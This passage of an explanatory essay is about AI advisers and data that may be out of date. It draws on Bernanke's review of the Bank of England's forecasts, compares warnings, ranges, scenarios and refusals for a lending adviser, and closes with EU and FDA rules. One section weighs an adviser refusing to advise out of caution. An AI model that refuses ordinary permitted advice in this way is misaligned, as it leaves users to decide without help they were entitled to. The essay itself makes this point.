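The Bank's policy committee then used its judgement to adjust the charts, widening the fan if the times seemed unusually uncertain or tilting it upwards if high inflation seemed the greater risk. Bernanke found little or no data or analysis behind these adjustments, so the bands looked more precise than the committee's knowledge justified. The public took little notice of the charts, and the media rarely showed them.

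In their place, he proposed a regular account of the Bank's past errors and their causes, a description of the main risks in words, and more use of scenarios. A scenario is a forecast that rests on a stated assumption, such as energy prices 20% higher than expected. The Bank can use scenarios to work out what a policy would do if the Bank were wrong about how the economy works, as it could be when it relies on a stale relationship.

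Bernanke also criticised making each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, because this can hide a structural break. He regarded a long run of errors in the same direction as a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model. Castle and colleagues trace such errors to shifts in the average.

Some of the Bank's forecasts went wrong because they rested on assumptions about policy that few people believed. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing more about households' energy bills, although most people expected the government to act. The Bank had stated the assumption, but Bernanke warned that such forecasts could reduce public confidence in the Bank if people didn't understand the assumption or the media left it out. An adviser that assumes a debt-relief scheme will end on schedule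 should say so next to its forecast, so that the user sees it.

There is still disagreement about how outdated the Bank's model was. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* argues that the Bank probably relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. Taylor, a member of the policy committee, said in his speech *Central reservations* (2026) that the Bank's own evaluation attributed much of the largest error to energy prices and other global factors. Bernanke found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened to a similar degree, which supports global shocks as the main cause, though the banks may also have shared a mistaken assumption. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

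### Scenarios without a central forecast

The Bank didn't follow all of Bernanke's advice. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank would keep the fan charts for the time being, but base them only on past errors and describe the balance of risks in words. It would also publish scenarios where they were useful. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for February (2026) contained a central projection and several scenarios.

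The central projection soon became outdated. It showed inflation falling to 2.0% in April, but war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and inflation was 2.8%. The April *Monetary Policy Report* replaced the central forecast with three scenarios. In the mildest, as Reuters (2026) summarised it, energy prices followed the path that futures markets implied, and inflation peaked at just over 3.5% at the end of the year.

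Taylor argued that scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because people need to know what a scenario departs from. Without a forecast or any probabilities, readers may assume that the middle scenario is the most likely. The three scenarios were far from equally likely. Taylor placed the two milder ones near the centre of the range of outcomes, while the third assumed energy prices that the Bank's staff put at about the 95th percentile.

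Each more severe scenario also combined a worse energy shock with a stronger response from wages and other prices, so readers couldn't tell how much each contributed. When Taylor separated them, the energy shock explained most of the differences in the first year, while the response of wages and prices mattered mainly in the second and third years. Wage data from the first few months would therefore have been little help in deciding which scenario was coming true. An adviser that tells a user to watch an indicator should check that the indicator can show the change in time.

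A lender's adviser could follow Taylor's suggestion of attaching probabilities to scenarios. It might say there is a four in five chance that defaults have stayed at about 5% and a one in five chance that they have risen to about 10%.

### When a warning matters to the lender

Whether the lender needs a warning depends on what it would do differently. A lender that breaks even at 7% and fears a rise from 5% to 10% should stop when the chance of a break passes 40%. The general formula for this limit is

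(break-even rate − old rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)

If the lender instead fears a rise to 20%, a chance of just over 13% is enough to reverse the advice. If it charges enough interest to break even at 12%, a rise to 10% can't reverse the advice, so a warning about it would only distract.

A warning can be worthwhile even when the probability that the default rate has risen is well below 40%, because the lender may be able to find out more before it decides. Suppose the lender breaks even on a batch of 100 loans if seven default, and each default above or below seven changes its profit by $5,000. The batch then earns $10,000 if the default rate is still 5% and loses $15,000 if it has risen to 10%. The table shows the lender's average gain from a check that settles which rate is right.

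| Chance of a break | Best decision without a check | Average gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 | Lend | $250 |
| 15% | Lend | $2,250 |
| 36% | Lend, but only just | $5,400 |
| 40% | Either | $6,000 |
| 73% | Stop | $2,700 |

At a 15% chance of a break, for instance, the check has a 15% chance of saving the lender $15,000. At 73%, it has a 27% chance of showing that the lender can safely keep lending and earn $10,000. Checking is most valuable at 40%, where lending and not lending have the same expected value.

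If the check costs $1,500, it is worth making whenever the chance of a break is between 10% and 85%, so this is also a reasonable range for a warning. Below 10%, the lender can lend without checking, and above 85%, it can stop lending without checking. Few checks settle the question completely, which makes them less valuable and narrows the range. The range widens if the result will guide several months of lending instead of one batch.

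### Three sample messages

Suppose the adviser learned its 5% default rate from loan outcomes between January 2024 and August 2025. If it has found no sign of change, a short message is enough:

> Lending looks profitable. About 5% of loans defaulted between January 2024 and August 2025, and you break even at 7%. Recent outcomes give no sign that this rate has become too high or too low. You can check it again when next month's outcomes arrive.

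Now suppose a debt-relief law took effect on 1 September 2025, and no loans made since then have reached their end:

> The 5% default rate comes from data for January 2024 to August 2025, before the debt-relief law. It is probably too low now, because the law makes falling behind less costly for borrowers. There is roughly a one in five chance that the rate is now about 10%, which would make lending unprofitable. Before you approve the next batch, I suggest checking what happened to defaults in places that already have a similar law.

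In the last case, the CUSUM score has reached its threshold:

> I recommend that you stop making new loans for now. The 5% default rate is based on data from January 2024 to August 2025, but 45 of the 450 outcomes since then (10%) were defaults. The 5% rate is almost certainly too low now. The 10% rate may be slightly too high, because alarms often follow an unlucky run of defaults. I would first check whether the way you record defaults has changed, then whether the rise affects all borrowers or only some.

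Each message gives the dates of the data, the likely direction of any error and something to check. A general caveat such as "this information may be out of date" gives none of these. It could make the lender trust the figure less without helping it decide whether to lend.

The one in five chance in the second message is a judgement, since there are no outcomes under the new law. The adviser should be able to explain where it came from, for example by listing earlier relief laws and what happened to defaults after each. Otherwise the estimate has the same fault that Bernanke found in the fan charts. These messages are untested, so a lender could try them on some of its loan officers before adopting them.

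### The objection that people ignore constant warnings

If an adviser attaches a caveat to every answer, users may stop reading it. Suppose a break happens once every five years and the adviser takes about five months to detect it. A warning about stale data in every monthly report would then matter in five reports out of 60. A loan officer who learns to skip the warning because it is usually irrelevant will probably skip it in those five reports too.

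Hospital staff call this problem alert fatigue. When they receive many alerts that require no action, they start to ignore all of them, including the important ones. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, which shows that alerts can become a burden, but nobody measured how many important alerts staff had missed as a result.

The Bank of England's fan charts are closer to a standing caveat, since they appeared with every forecast in much the same form. Most of the journalists and market participants whom Bernanke interviewed thought the charts had little value for communication. They were also hard to interpret, so familiarity may not have been the only reason.

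All advice based on past data could be out of date, so adding the same caveat to every answer can't help users choose between them. A user who took the caveat seriously every time would never act on any of the advice.

The natural reply is to warn only when outdated data could change the decision. The lender's adviser would then give a warning after a new debt-relief law, but not after an ordinary month. With a 1 in 60 chance of a break each month, warnings would be rare, so the lender would have more reason to read them.

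Under this policy, users may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee, even though the adviser may have missed a change. The adviser also has to know what would change the decision. A lender can supply its break-even rate, but someone who asks a chat assistant about a loan to a friend's restaurant has probably never worked one out. The assistant could ask how much the person can afford to lose, or state the failure rate at which the loan would become a bad idea.

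An AI adviser could deal with part of the first problem by giving the date of the data in every answer and saving the warning for cases where it matters. A phrase like "between January 2024 and August 2025" is short and requires no action from the user. It lets users who know of a later change notice that the figure predates it, even if the adviser has missed the change.

### Warnings, wider ranges, scenarios and refusals

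A warning is only one way an adviser can respond to a possible break. The table compares four responses for a lender facing a one-in-five chance that its default rate has doubled.

| Response | What the lender would receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5%, probably too low because of the new law, with something to check | Of little use if the lender can't check anything |
| Wider range | Somewhere between 4% and 12% | Hides which values are likely and why |
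| Scenarios | Four in five chance of about 5%, one in five of about 10% | Leaves out possibilities nobody thought of |
| Refusal | No estimate until new outcomes arrive | Leaves the lender to guess |

Widening the range is the easiest option to automate, and giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly. But it suits gradual drift better than an abrupt break. If the rate may have doubled, it is probably near either 5% or 10%, so the middle of a range from 4% to 12% is one of the less likely values. Participants in van der Bles and colleagues' research also barely responded to the width of a range, so a lender might not notice that it had grown from two percentage points to eight.

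Scenarios describe an abrupt break better because they present the two possibilities separately. They also let the lender plan, for example by deciding now to stop if nine or more of the next 100 loans default. But scenarios take more effort to prepare and read, and a user who wants to know whether to lend may not want two answers. The adviser can add which decision is better on average, which here is to lend, because the expected default rate is 6%.

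If an adviser refuses to advise out of caution, the lender still has to decide what to do with the next application. The lender will rely on its own judgement, and Massey and Wu's results suggest that it will overreact or underreact. Refusal makes sense when the adviser has nothing useful to add, such as when a law has no precedent and any probability would be made up. Even then, the adviser can give the old figure with its date, explain why it may no longer apply and suggest a small trial.

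The best standard response for the lender is probably a warning with a probability and a check, with full scenarios for large decisions such as setting next year's budget. No experiment described here compares the four responses directly, so this preference is based more on the structure of the decision than on evidence about users.

### What the rules require

Developers may also have a legal duty to watch for outdated models. The EU's AI Act treats a system that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its developer must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and provide instructions that state the expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the maintenance required. A lender that uses the system must monitor it too. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for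 AI in products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in December 2024 that lets makers of AI medical devices get approval in advance for specified changes, such as retraining on newer data. The maker has to describe how it will test each change and assess the risks. Draft guidance from January 2025 also encourages makers to plan how they will monitor a device's performance in use. For a sepsis model, the plan could include regular checks of how many alerts were correct, though treatment can distort that figure.

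The instructions that the AI Act requires go to the organisation that uses the system, so a loan officer will learn the dates of the data only if the lender passes them on. The duties for high-risk systems also depend on a system's purpose, so a general chat assistant that answers a question about lending to a friend's restaurant would probably fall outside them. Its developer would then decide whether the answer gives the date of the data.
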